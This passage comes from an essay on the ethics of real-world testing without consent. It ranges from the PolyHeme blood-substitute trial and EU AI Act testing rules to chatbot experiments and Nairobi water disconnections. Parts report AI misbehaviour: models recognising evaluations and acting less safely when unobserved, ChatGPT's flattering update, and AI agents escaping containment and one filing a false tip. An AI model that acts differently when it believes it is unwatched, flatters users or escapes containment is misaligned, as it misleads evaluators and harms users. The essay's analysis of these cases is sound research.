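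Northfield's chief executive, Steven Gould, said the results were best understood as evidence about bleeding patients who cannot get blood quickly. He noted that 47 million Americans live more than an hour from a trauma center that has blood. But the trial took place in cities, where half the patients reached a hospital within 26 minutes. The review article *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier* concludes that the trial therefore did not reproduce the rural and military conditions it was meant to represent, and that the trial's design contributed to PolyHeme's failure to win approval.

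### The objection to the hospital phase

Three specialists in research ethics, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected to the trial while it was still running. US senator Charles Grassley, who was investigating it, attached their open letter to one of his own (Grassley (2006)). They supported research without consent in emergencies, and they accepted the ambulance phase because salt water can't correct hemorrhagic shock and crews had nothing better. They objected to the hospital phase because blood, the standard treatment, was available there, and the trial withheld it from people who had not agreed to go without it.

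A Northfield spokeswoman told Agres that the trial met the FDA's criteria, and cited growing evidence that early transfusions can harm trauma patients' immune systems. In their letter, Kipnis and colleagues conceded that blood has serious drawbacks and that nobody knew whether blood or PolyHeme was better, so the hospital phase satisfied equipoise. But they argued that equipoise only justifies asking patients to join a trial. Skipping consent also requires that the existing treatment be unsatisfactory, and if any treatment with known risks counts as unsatisfactory, almost every treatment does.

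They also asked who would benefit from the 12 hours without blood. Such a long wait is rare for civilians in a city but common for wounded soldiers who cannot reach a field hospital. If the design served soldiers, the patients bore a risk for people in a different situation, which is hard to reconcile with the condition of direct benefit.

Several review boards noticed the problem with the hospital phase and refused to approve the trial. Kipnis and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had formally told the FDA or the other boards about these refusals, as the rule requires. They tried to warn the boards directly but could not get a list of contacts in time. Boards in 18 states approved the trial. Formal review therefore does not guarantee a sound design, especially when each board works alone.

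*Getting the ethics right regarding research in the emergency setting* (2007) instead recommends reconsidering the condition about existing treatments itself. A strict reading would make it hard to improve on an emergency treatment that works moderately well, since doctors could never compare it with a rival in patients who cannot consent.

### Who knew about the trial

People who did not want PolyHeme could wear a light-blue wristband that read "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". They first had to learn of the trial, then get a wristband and keep it on indefinitely in case of an accident. Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital* told people in Durham, North Carolina, to request one by letter, phone or email. A driver passing through the state would have had little chance of knowing about the trial.

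In a letter to the FDA, Grassley complained that the trial made every American a potential "guinea pig" without a practical warning. He cited a report that meetings held by Loyola University's hospital system in Chicago drew an average of zero to five people. Researchers in Oregon suspended their part in the trial after poorly attended meetings left them without local approval. Glenn McGee, a bioethicist who had looked at community surveys about the trial, told Agres that a "shockingly small number" of people knew of it.

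Consultation may still be useful despite these failures. Researchers prepared more thoroughly for a recent trial comparing two sedatives for patients who urgently need a breathing tube. *Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes a survey of 789 patients and relatives in the waiting rooms of emergency departments and intensive care units, who were much closer to the situation than the average resident. About 92 percent either agreed with going ahead without consent or were indifferent, though combining the two groups may overstate support. According to the trial's consultation report, nine town halls drew 156 people, who stressed that patients should be told promptly that they had been enrolled.

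Even a good consultation reaches only some of the people who might end up in a trial. The review *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* notes that researchers do not have to show how successful their consultation was. A board can therefore know that meetings took place but not whether the public knew about the trial. Asking a random sample of residents whether they had heard of it would be a simple check.

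### What the EU requires for testing high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or grading students. Others are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which EU law already regulates.

Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. The company must first send a testing plan to the national regulator, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, which gives the amended text. If the regulator does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it for another six months if it notifies the regulator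 first.

Article 61 requires "freely-given informed consent" before anyone takes part, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* sets out. Participants must be told the test's purpose and length, any possible inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. The main exception covers law enforcement systems when seeking consent would make the test impossible. Such a test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the authorities must delete their data afterwards.

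Companies must also protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability, and have qualified staff oversee the test. It must be possible to reverse or disregard anything the system predicts, recommends or decides. This requirement works well for a job application, because a person can look at it again, but less well for advice, because correcting the advice doesn't always undo what someone did after reading it.

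If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem immediately or stop the test. Article 60 of the AI Act makes the company liable under existing EU and national law for any damage the test causes, including to bystanders. The Act does not set up a compensation fund, and an injured person still has to bring a claim.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. They agree on a plan, which may include testing in real conditions. If the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

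### Which systems are covered, and from when

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not a high-risk system just because people ask it for medical or emotional advice. Article 60 therefore does not apply to ordinary tests on its users. The article could apply to a chatbot built to screen job applicants, but only before release. Both of OpenAI's 2025 tests changed a service that was already on the market.

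A chatbot company might be able to use a sandbox voluntarily. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows but does not require the EU's AI Office to set up a sandbox for systems built on general-purpose AI models when the same corporate group makes both the system and the model, as with ChatGPT.

The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and changed several dates.

| Rule | Date |
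|---|---|
| Article 60 on real-world testing applies | August 2, 2026 |
| Each member state must have a sandbox running | August 2, 2027 |
| Main duties apply to high-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Main duties apply to AI in the products in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The first date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The amendments also extended Article 60, which had covered only Annex III, to many Annex I products.

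Vehicles, aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery are in a separate part of Annex I. The new *Article 60a* lets each country decide whether to allow real-world testing of AI in these products, and requires any country that allows it to adopt a framework for it. This article is the most relevant to driverless cars, though other EU and national laws on vehicle testing still apply.

The new dates give companies an incentive to skip testing, because until December 2027 EU law treats a careful test more strictly than an untested release. A company that wants to test a hiring system before release needs a plan, a regulator's approval and every participant's consent. If it puts the system on the market instead, the main high-risk duties do not yet apply. A system already on the market by the deadline can stay there without meeting those duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.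 The DETOUR Act would have treated testing in much the same way in the United States.

### What replaces consent, and what a chatbot company could do

The US rule lets researchers substitute a set of protections for individual consent, but only for patients who are close to death and cannot be asked. The EU accepts almost no substitute for consent. Because participants have agreed, however, it does not require that they stand to benefit or that anyone consult the public. Companies must register tests in an EU database, but the public can see an entry only if the company allows it.

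Neither rule would apply to a US chatbot company that gives a new suicide-prevention safeguard to a random half of its users, though the company could still try to meet the conditions voluntarily.

| Condition | US emergency research | EU high-risk testing | Could the company meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | Required | Not required | Only for a few users |
| Consent | Not needed if impossible to get | Required, with a police exception | Yes, by asking account holders in advance |
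| Direct benefit | Required | Not required | Perhaps, if earlier tests look promising |
| Consultation and public notice | Required | Not required | Yes |
| Outside approval | Review board and FDA | National regulator | Yes, from an independent board |
| Independent monitoring | Required | Regulator may inspect | Yes |
| Later notice | Required | Consent comes first | Yes, by message |
| Reversible outcomes | Not required | Required | For account settings, but not for all advice |

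The company would not qualify for the US exception, because most of its users are not in danger and it can ask them all for consent before any of them reaches a crisis. Unlike an ambulance crew, which has never met its next patient, a chatbot company already has accounts for most of its users. Users could agree to a future random test without learning which version they had, so the results would often still be usable.

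The company could meet most of the other conditions fairly cheaply. It could announce the test in a message to every user, which is easier than contacting a dying patient's relatives, as emergency doctors do. It could also consult people who have been suicidal, appoint an outside committee to watch for harm, and inform participants after the test.

Protecting vulnerable people is harder. The company could exclude users who say they are under 18, but excluding everyone with signs of depression would leave out the people the safeguard is meant to help.

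### The argument over a governance gap

Taylor defines experimentation broadly enough to cover the public release of generative AI, and compares the present situation with medicine before its research scandals. In Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor argues that current rules leave individuals responsible for their own safety even though they are the subjects of an experiment. Taylor also doubts that a sandbox can contain generative AI, because so many other products already build on it.

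Mollen (2025) makes a more detailed case in *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. Mollen accepts that developers need real-world tests, because laboratory tests may miss what a language model does in a classroom or an office. But university scientists usually need ethics review for such tests, while companies and public bodies usually do not. This difference creates the loophole that Grimmelmann called IRB laundering. The two accounts are not entirely independent, since Taylor sat on the committee that examined Mollen's thesis.

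University oversight also fails at times. Sen and colleagues describe how University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would catch it. The researchers had not told the maintainers or obtained proper approval first.

Mollen does not think companies can simply copy the rules of medical research. Consent, the right to leave and the protection of vulnerable people all require researchers to know who their subjects are, which is often impossible in a public place. Mollen calls this the identification problem, and quotes two political scientists who think technology can largely solve it: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." They are mostly right about people with chatbot accounts, but the problem remains for bystanders, such as the owners of websites that an AI agent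 visits. The EU's consent rule does not help bystanders either, because it protects only people who take part in a test.

No one outside the company examines a risky test before it starts. Defenders of the companies can reply that this gap is smaller than it looks, because consumer protection law, liability law and regulators already cover harmful products. But these mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and people who never learn of a test cannot complain about it.

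### Would review slow safety fixes?

The main drawback of such a review is delay. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which coordinated the sedative trial, spent 12 months on consultation and disclosure. A chatbot company that discovered a dangerous fault could not reasonably wait that long. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* describes the traditional methods as slow and expensive, and says it is unclear how well they reach the people concerned. Mollen adds that mandatory review can turn ethics into a checklist.

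The EU's 30-day limit is a more realistic comparison for software. If OpenAI had submitted a plan on the day it announced its router, a regulator could have answered at about the time users noticed the router, 25 days later. Slingshot's tests on Ash would have been delayed more. The eight rounds took about 16 days, and a separate 30-day review for each could have added as many as 240 days. A reviewer could avoid this by approving all eight rounds in one plan, with limits on what the company may change and a rule for when to stop.

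If a safeguard works, even a month's delay leaves people in crisis without it. Urgent fixes should therefore not have to wait for review. When OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, a review would only have prolonged the harm. A company could call almost any change urgent, so it should have to report each emergency fix soon afterwards and explain why the fix could not wait. The exemption also should not cover a control group, since a company sure enough of a fix to skip review has little reason to withhold it from half its users.

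## When a realistic test is worth its risk

Independent review can stop a badly designed test, but reviewers still need a way to judge whether a well-designed one is worth its risk. That depends largely on what testing on real people can reveal that a safer method could not, which varies widely among the cases.

| Case | What exposure revealed | Could a safer method have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
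| Facebook's News Feed experiment | A tiny effect on users' wording | Yes, with tens of thousands of volunteers |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | People preferred a flattering model | A written test for flattery would have shown the danger |
| ChatGPT's safety router | It reacted to affection, and users resented it | Stored messages could have shown the trigger but not the resentment |
| Reddit experiment | AI persuaded people who suspected nothing | Partly, with volunteers |
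| AI agents on outside systems | Containment failed, and Claude filed a false tip | Mostly, by blocking what the agent tried to send |
| Driverless cars | How the software handles rare events on real roads | Only in part |
| Hawthorn drill | Nothing that the state has published | Yes, with an announced drill |
| PolyHeme trial | Patients on PolyHeme did not survive more often | No |

Exposing people to risk was hardest to avoid in the PolyHeme trial, because researchers can't learn from an archive or simulation whether a blood substitute keeps a bleeding person alive. Driverless cars also eventually have to be tested on public roads, since nobody can list in advance everything that happens there. Uber's car had not reached that stage, because engineers could still have discovered on a closed track, using a dummy, that its design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

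Testing under realistic conditions did little good when the organizers measured the wrong thing. OpenAI tried its flattering update on real users and recorded what they liked, but the danger was that they would like it too much. Facebook's experiment is less clear-cut. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. That is a lot of volunteers, but a service of Facebook's size could have recruited them.

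### Models that recognize tests

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses in the tests that AI companies usually run before a release. The questions may not cover the uses that go wrong. Evaluators often choose questions because they are difficult, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. And a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

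Newer models are better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model in the study scored highest.

The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what models notice unprompted. Evidence on whether recognizing a test changes behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, checked the models' written reasoning during dangerous tasks for suspicion of a test. Suspicion appeared in 19 percent of single-response episodes and 6 percent of step-by-step ones. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,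 which behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39 percent of its others. If this pattern is general, tests make models look safer than they are. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues that found only a limited effect.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected a test. Disguising tests better may not always help. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

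### Safer methods, from archives to staged rollouts

Models may recognize an artificial test, which is a good reason to make tests realistic, but a realistic test need not be run on live users. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A newer model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

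A detector classified at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations, and its rate for conversations from the archive method was close to that for real ones. For misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the archive method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI could have tested its router in a similar way, by running it on stored messages and counting the affectionate ones it would have switched.

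An archive cannot show how people respond to a new model, so it would miss a delusion that grows over weeks of flattery. It is also likely to miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. One of the forecasts was 21 times too low. Testing an unreleased model as an agent with live tools could cause the damage the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough background material, an AI judge could not tell the imitations from real sessions.

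An AI model can play the user in a test, replying to the chatbot over many turns without putting anyone in danger. This suits subjects such as self-harm, but the simulation depends on how well the model imitates people. It can show that a chatbot encourages a deluded user, but not whether a real person would then stop taking medication.

Paid volunteers have real reactions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. An ethics board approved the study, and participants gave informed consent. The researchers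 watched for extreme use, told participants where to find mental-health support, and paid $100 to those who finished.

The final analysis covered 981 people. On average, they became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it, though loneliness may have caused the heavy use. At average levels of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded with heavier use.

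The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average changes may have come from holidays or the season. More than 60 percent of those enrolled were missing from the final analysis, and people whom the chatbot upset may have been more likely to drop out. The trial was also far too small to detect rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a group of 981 has about a 9 percent chance of including at least one case.

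Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined this trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million real conversations. They note that live data captures natural habits on a huge scale, while volunteers with assigned topics and voices may behave unnaturally. In both datasets, a small number of heavy users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so a service-wide average could hide harm to them. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who choose to take part, but OpenAI began its routing test later that year without asking users whether they wanted to take part.

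Opt-in testers, such as those in OpenAI's proposed alpha phase, use an unfinished version for their own purposes, so they behave more naturally than people given assigned tasks. But they know the version is new and may look for faults that other users would miss.

A staged rollout reaches people who would never volunteer for a test. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested software on Instagram and Facebook that chooses how to respond to suspected bots, for example by blocking them or setting a puzzle. Compared with the existing system, it cut the automated collection of users' data by 59 percent on Instagram and 4.5 percent on Facebook. When attackers learned to evade one response, the software chose it less often. Archived data could not have shown this, because the attackers recorded in it cannot react to a new defense. Live testing also burdened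 innocent users, and the team had to adjust the system after seeing signs that it was too strict on the mobile website.

A company should therefore start with the archive and expose people only to answer the questions that remain.

### How many people a test has to expose

Suppose a change to a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and the harm never happens otherwise. The chance that a test on *n* users includes at least one case is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95 percent:

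n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Kalra and Paddock's calculation for driverless cars uses the same method. A test of this size harms three people on average, while launching the change untested to 500 million users would harm 50,000.

If a test has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case, there is still a 5 percent chance that none occurs and the company launches the change. That risk amounts to an average of about 2,500 people harmed after launch. A larger test would protect more people. If the company notices every case and cancels the launch when it finds one, total expected harm is lowest with about 108,000 test users, when an average of 11 people would be harmed during the test and one after launch.

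The company can reduce the harm further by adding users gradually. If it notices the first case of harm immediately and stops, the test harms at most one person. This doesn't work for a fault that takes weeks to hurt anyone, because the company may have added many more users by then.

Companies usually miss some cases of harm. If the company notices only a tenth of them, it needs to test on about 300,000 users for a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one. A test of that size harms 30 people on average, and the company never hears about 27 of them.

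Many harms also have a background rate, which means they happen to some users anyway. One mental-health crisis among the test users then proves nothing, and the company needs a control group. If *p*₁ is the rate without the change and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of users needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two values of 1.645 set a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of detecting a real increase. If the change raises the crisis rate from 10 to 11 per 10,000 users, the company needs about 2.3 million users in each group.

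| Situation | Users who get the change | People it harms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No background rate, every case noticed | 30,000 | 3 |
| No background rate, a tenth of cases noticed | 300,000 | 30 |
| Background rate of 1 in 10,000, every case noticed | 325,000 | 32 |
| Background rate of 1 in 1,000, every case noticed | 2.3 million | 230 |

All these numbers are far below 50,000, but that alone doesn't justify every test, because a company can also leave its service as it is, which adds no new harm. If the change only makes a chatbot a little more entertaining, even three serious injuries are too many. But waiting also harms people when the change is likely to prevent more harm than it causes, as RAND argued about driverless cars.

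The size of the service also matters. A company with 50,000 users would harm five people by launching untested and three by testing on 30,000 first, so it gains little from a live test and should rely on safer methods.

Counting injuries is also a poor way to find a danger that can be detected before anyone is hurt. Suppose 1 user in 100 receives a bad answer, and 1 in 100 of those users is then hurt. If reviewers can recognize the bad answer, checking the answers given to about 300 users gives them a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and the expected number of people hurt is 0.03. The company could also look for the bad answer in an archive test, which would hurt nobody. A test that would harm 230 people is very hard to justify if a method like this is available.

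The calculation also applies to safeguards. If a safeguard would save 1 user in 10,000 from serious harm, withholding it from a control group of 30,000 means that three people, on average, will suffer harm it would have prevented.

### How Netflix limits deliberate faults

In chaos engineering, software engineers deliberately break part of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), which describes the practice at Netflix, lists running these experiments on the live service as one of its four principles.

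*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how Netflix contains the damage from its experiments on live users. In the paper's main example, engineers want to know whether people can still watch videos after a failure in the component that remembers where they left off. The system makes that component fail for a random 1 percent of active users and uses another 1 percent as a control group. It sends each group to its own small set of servers and counts successful and failed video starts every second. If the fault hurts viewers too much, the system automatically stops the experiment, which removes the fault and returns everyone to the normal servers.

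Netflix limits these experiments to a combined 5 percent of the traffic in each of its three server regions. They run only between 9 and 5 on weekdays, when engineers are likely to be at work. The automated program also skips faults that engineers already know would hurt viewers. It has still found weaknesses, including components that mattered more than their owners had realized.

These precautions can miss harm to a small group. If few people own a certain brand of television, all of them could lose the service without noticeably changing the total. Including more of them in the experiment would reveal the problem but also expose more of them to the fault, which Netflix's engineers were reluctant to do. A chatbot company has the same difficulty with users who are psychotic or suicidal, and the harm could be much worse.

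Some engineers would rather not test on the live service. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the field, cites writers who recommend testing on a separate copy of the system, or accept live experiments only when engineers can control the fault.

Limiting a test to a few users and stopping it automatically if problems appear would suit many chatbot tests, but reversing a change quickly is less effective for chatbots than for video streaming. Netflix can restore a video almost at once. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its flattering model, and could not take back advice that people had already followed.

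### Van de Poel's conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel asks when it is acceptable to try out a new technology on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of it in use, whether or not anyone has designed a formal experiment. He begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too well established to change. Van de Poel concludes that developers should introduce it gradually, monitor its effects and use what they learn to improve it.

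His conditions for an acceptable experiment come from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and being just. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* notes that he added a fifth, responsibility. According to *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, calling the introduction of a technology an experiment implies that if the results are unacceptable, society can stop or adjust it, or people can withdraw.

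By these standards, Uber's test in Tempe failed to avoid harm, because the company had switched off a working braking system. The Reddit experiment failed to respect autonomy, because the researchers could have asked the moderators and chose not to.

Van de Poel does not require informed consent in every case. Developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect, and may not know enough about the risks to inform them. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one person block a technology, however much it would benefit society. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may still be too strict, and he doubts that approval by a majority counts as informed consent. He still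 thinks collective approval may be justifiable as another way of respecting autonomy.

This reasoning suits driverless cars better than chatbots, because one chatbot user's refusal keeps only that person out of the test.

### Harming a few to protect many

Under the exposure calculation, a test that injures three people is justified if it prevents 50,000 injuries. A critic can object that benefits to many people do not entitle a company to use a few without their agreement. Doctors may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others, even though more people would survive.

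The usual reply is that a test spreads a small risk rather than picking out a victim. Suppose the company chooses its test users at random and would otherwise launch the change to everyone. Testing on 108,000 people then lowers each user's risk, before anyone is selected, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 42 million. Unlike the healthy patient, who has no reason to welcome the operation, every user has reason to prefer the test to an untested launch.

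This is a strong reply, but it depends on the company choosing test users at random from the people who would get the change anyway. It does not cover a website owner whose forms an AI agent fills in, or users the company picks because they are unlikely to complain. It also assumes the company would otherwise launch the change, which is the company's own choice.

Having a good reason to agree is also different from agreeing. People may refuse a risk worth taking because they are ill, are grieving, or do not trust the company, and they need not justify themselves.

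A large company can usually respect such refusals and still run its test. If 5 percent of 500 million users volunteered, the company would have 25 million people, more than five times as many as the largest test in the table needs, including its control group. The volunteers might differ from other users, and the company might have to work harder to recruit isolated people. These problems make the results less certain, but they are a weak reason to enroll people who have not agreed.

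Weighing a test's expected benefits against its harms matters more when nobody can ask the people at risk for consent, as with an unconscious patient or a pedestrian. Even then, a net benefit is not enough to justify the test. The hospital phase of the PolyHeme trial, for example, would not have been justified even if it had helped save many soldiers later.

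## Who should carry the risk of a test

Even a test worth its risk has to expose someone to that risk, and the people who run the test usually choose whom. In most of the earlier cases, the people they chose could not refuse.

| Case | People exposed | People who stood to gain | People who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's News Feed experiment | 689,003 users, some of them minors | Facebook, the researchers and perhaps later users | Nobody |
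| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | A small test group, then everyone | OpenAI, and users if the model had been better | Nobody |
| ChatGPT's safety router | Mostly users who wrote about feelings | Users in crisis | Nobody |
| Reddit experiment | Members of the forum | The researchers, and platforms fighting propaganda | Nobody |
| AI agents on outside systems | Organizations with no part in the tests | AI developers, and the public if models become safer | Nobody |
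| Uber's test in Tempe | Other road users and the safety driver | Uber and future road users | The safety driver |
| Hawthorn drill | Patients, staff and police | Patients and staff, if the hospital learned from it | Nobody |
| PolyHeme trial | Patients in hemorrhagic shock | Northfield, and future patients far from a hospital | Anyone wearing the wristband |
| OpenAI's trial with MIT | Adult volunteers | OpenAI and other users | Everyone in the trial |

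Facebook and ChatGPT users could leave the service, but they could not refuse a test they had not heard of.

### Four ways to share the risk

It seems fair for the people who will benefit from a test to carry its risk, as Ash's users roughly did in Slingshot's tests. But the people who benefit most from a safeguard often do so because they are already in danger, so a company that followed this principle strictly would try an unproven suicide-prevention feature on suicidal users first.

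Picking test users at random stops a company from sparing its best customers or seeking out people who are unlikely to complain, but only among the users it makes eligible. Those users have the same chance of being selected, but their risk of harm can differ, because a change that mildly annoys most people may badly upset a few.

Alternatively, the people best able to bear harm could go first, as when drug companies try a new drug on healthy adults before giving it to patients. For a chatbot, this might mean adults with steady lives, friends to talk to and access to a doctor. Bad advice would probably do them less harm, but for the same reason, testing on them would reveal little about how the chatbot affects someone who is isolated and ill.

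A fixed ceiling on the risk to each person would rule out any test that exceeded it, however much others might gain. It would leave open who should face the risks below the ceiling.

### How the principles conflict

MacKay and Saylor argue in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection* that choosing research participants fairly involves four separate requirements, which often conflict. They wrote about medical research, but MacKay's later chapter, *Fair subject selection in clinical and social scientific research*, applies the same four requirements to social science.

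- **Fair inclusion:** a study should include enough different kinds of people for its results to benefit society fairly.
- **Fair burden sharing:** when taking part is likely to cost people more than they gain, those best able to bear the burden should carry it, and nobody should face an unacceptably high risk.
- **Fair opportunity:** when taking part is likely to benefit people, everyone suitable should have a fair chance to join.
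- **Fair distribution of third-party risks:** researchers should choose participants in a way that does not put unfair risks on bystanders.

In heart disease research, including a group can conflict with sharing burdens fairly. Researchers need to study low-income African American patients with several illnesses because treatments may work differently for them, but these patients already carry more burdens than most. In a proposed vaccine study that would have infected volunteers with the Zika virus, protecting participants conflicted with protecting bystanders. Healthy men could have borne the infection well, but the investigators suggested leaving them out because men were more likely than women to pass the virus to a sexual partner.

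MacKay and Saylor rank the upper limit on risk first. After that, they generally rank protecting bystanders next, then including the people the results should help, with sparing participants who are already burdened lower still. They compare the situation to a blood service whose donors are mostly poor, unwell and far from a clinic, where the pattern is unfair but turning the donors away would be worse.

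The blood donors volunteered, though, and MacKay and Saylor say their argument depends on consent. A company that enrolls users without asking therefore cannot use it to defend testing on people who are already struggling. They also doubt that their argument extends to children. They set a lower limit on risk for bystanders than for volunteers. For example, someone may fairly ask a neighbor to donate a kidney, but may not expose the neighbor to the same risk by dumping pollution on their land.

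They do not say at what level a risk becomes unacceptable, which a chatbot company would have to decide before applying their scheme. Schaefer (2020), in *Context is needed when assessing fair subject selection*, calls their four categories helpful but argues that judging fairness also requires context.

### Water disconnections in Nairobi

In 2018 Nairobi's water utility cut off the water to some homes in poor settlements as part of a randomized experiment. *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) reports that the utility had earlier connected compounds, groups of dwellings that share one tap, to piped water and sewers. Landlords paid part of the cost with loans and signed contracts that allowed the utility to disconnect them for not paying. By 2018 landlords were paying less than half of what they owed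 in bills and loan installments.

The researchers grouped 3,253 accounts in four settlements into 147 clusters by street, and randomly chose 73 of them for enforcement. In those 73 clusters, 649 compounds were far enough behind to qualify for disconnection. The researchers randomly assigned 327 of these compounds to receive a disconnection notice. The other 322 were exempt throughout the study, as were 674 similar compounds in the remaining clusters.

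Landlords got repeated warnings and could ask for a payment plan or a hardship exemption. The utility delivered notices to 299 compounds and found the other 28 already disconnected. It then cut off 96 compounds, about three-quarters of which had tenants.

The threat led more landlords to pay. Within a month, about 41 percent of landlords assigned to get a notice had made a payment, compared with 11 percent of those on streets without enforcement. After nine months, the figures were 53 and 33 percent. In a separate experiment, staff visited tenants and encouraged them to press their landlords to pay, but the visits had no effect.

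Coville and colleagues surveyed landlords and tenants about nine months after the disconnections. They found no significant difference in access to water, tenants' psychological well-being or their relations with landlords. But a survey that late would miss most of the hardship of living without a tap. The averages also cover every compound assigned to get a notice, and the utility cut off only 29 percent of those during the experiment, so any harm to the people who lost their water would appear at less than a third of its true size.

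#### Tenants and their landlords' debts

The landlords had run up the debts, but everyone in their compounds lost water. Rent included water in 93 percent of rental agreements, so many of these tenants had in effect already paid for it. Africa Is Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023) objects that the tenants had never signed the contract that the researchers treated as consent. One landlord told its authors that a disabled woman and his 95-year-old grandmother had to use basins as toilets after the disconnection. Many landlords said they had stopped paying because water came for only a few hours a week, if at all.

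Tenants had some protection, since they could see the notices, contact the utility, pay the bill themselves, or buy water from kiosks and vendors. But a tenant who paid the bill was paying someone else's debt. Coville and colleagues report that 2 out of 893 tenants declined the visit about the bill, but tenants had no chance to decline the disconnection.

Most of the disconnected compounds got their water back after the landlord paid something or agreed to a plan. *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* (Green, 2020) reported that some went without service for up to nine months.

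The landlords may have benefited. Those assigned to receive notices earned about $24 a month more in rent than the comparison group, apparently because more of them rented out rooms, but some of that gap existed before the experiment.

#### The defense that disconnection was already policy

The researchers replied that the utility already had a policy of disconnecting customers who did not pay, and that the study had reduced the risk. Under the formal rules, 82 percent of landlords qualified for disconnection. The study's stricter criteria cut this to 41 percent, and the utility disconnected 2.9 percent. In two settlements outside the study, meter readers found 8 percent of compounds disconnected. The comparison is loose because the 8 percent includes every compound without service on the day of the reading, while the 2.9 percent includes only those cut off during the experiment.

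In a footnote to the first version of the paper, *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums* (2020), Coville and colleagues wrote that the utility "rarely used that authority in slums" because it assumed people there could not pay. They later explained that the utility had already decided to enforce the policy more systematically. If so, the experiment postponed disconnection for the exempt compounds. But if the utility would otherwise have left most people connected, the experiment caused 96 compounds to lose their water.

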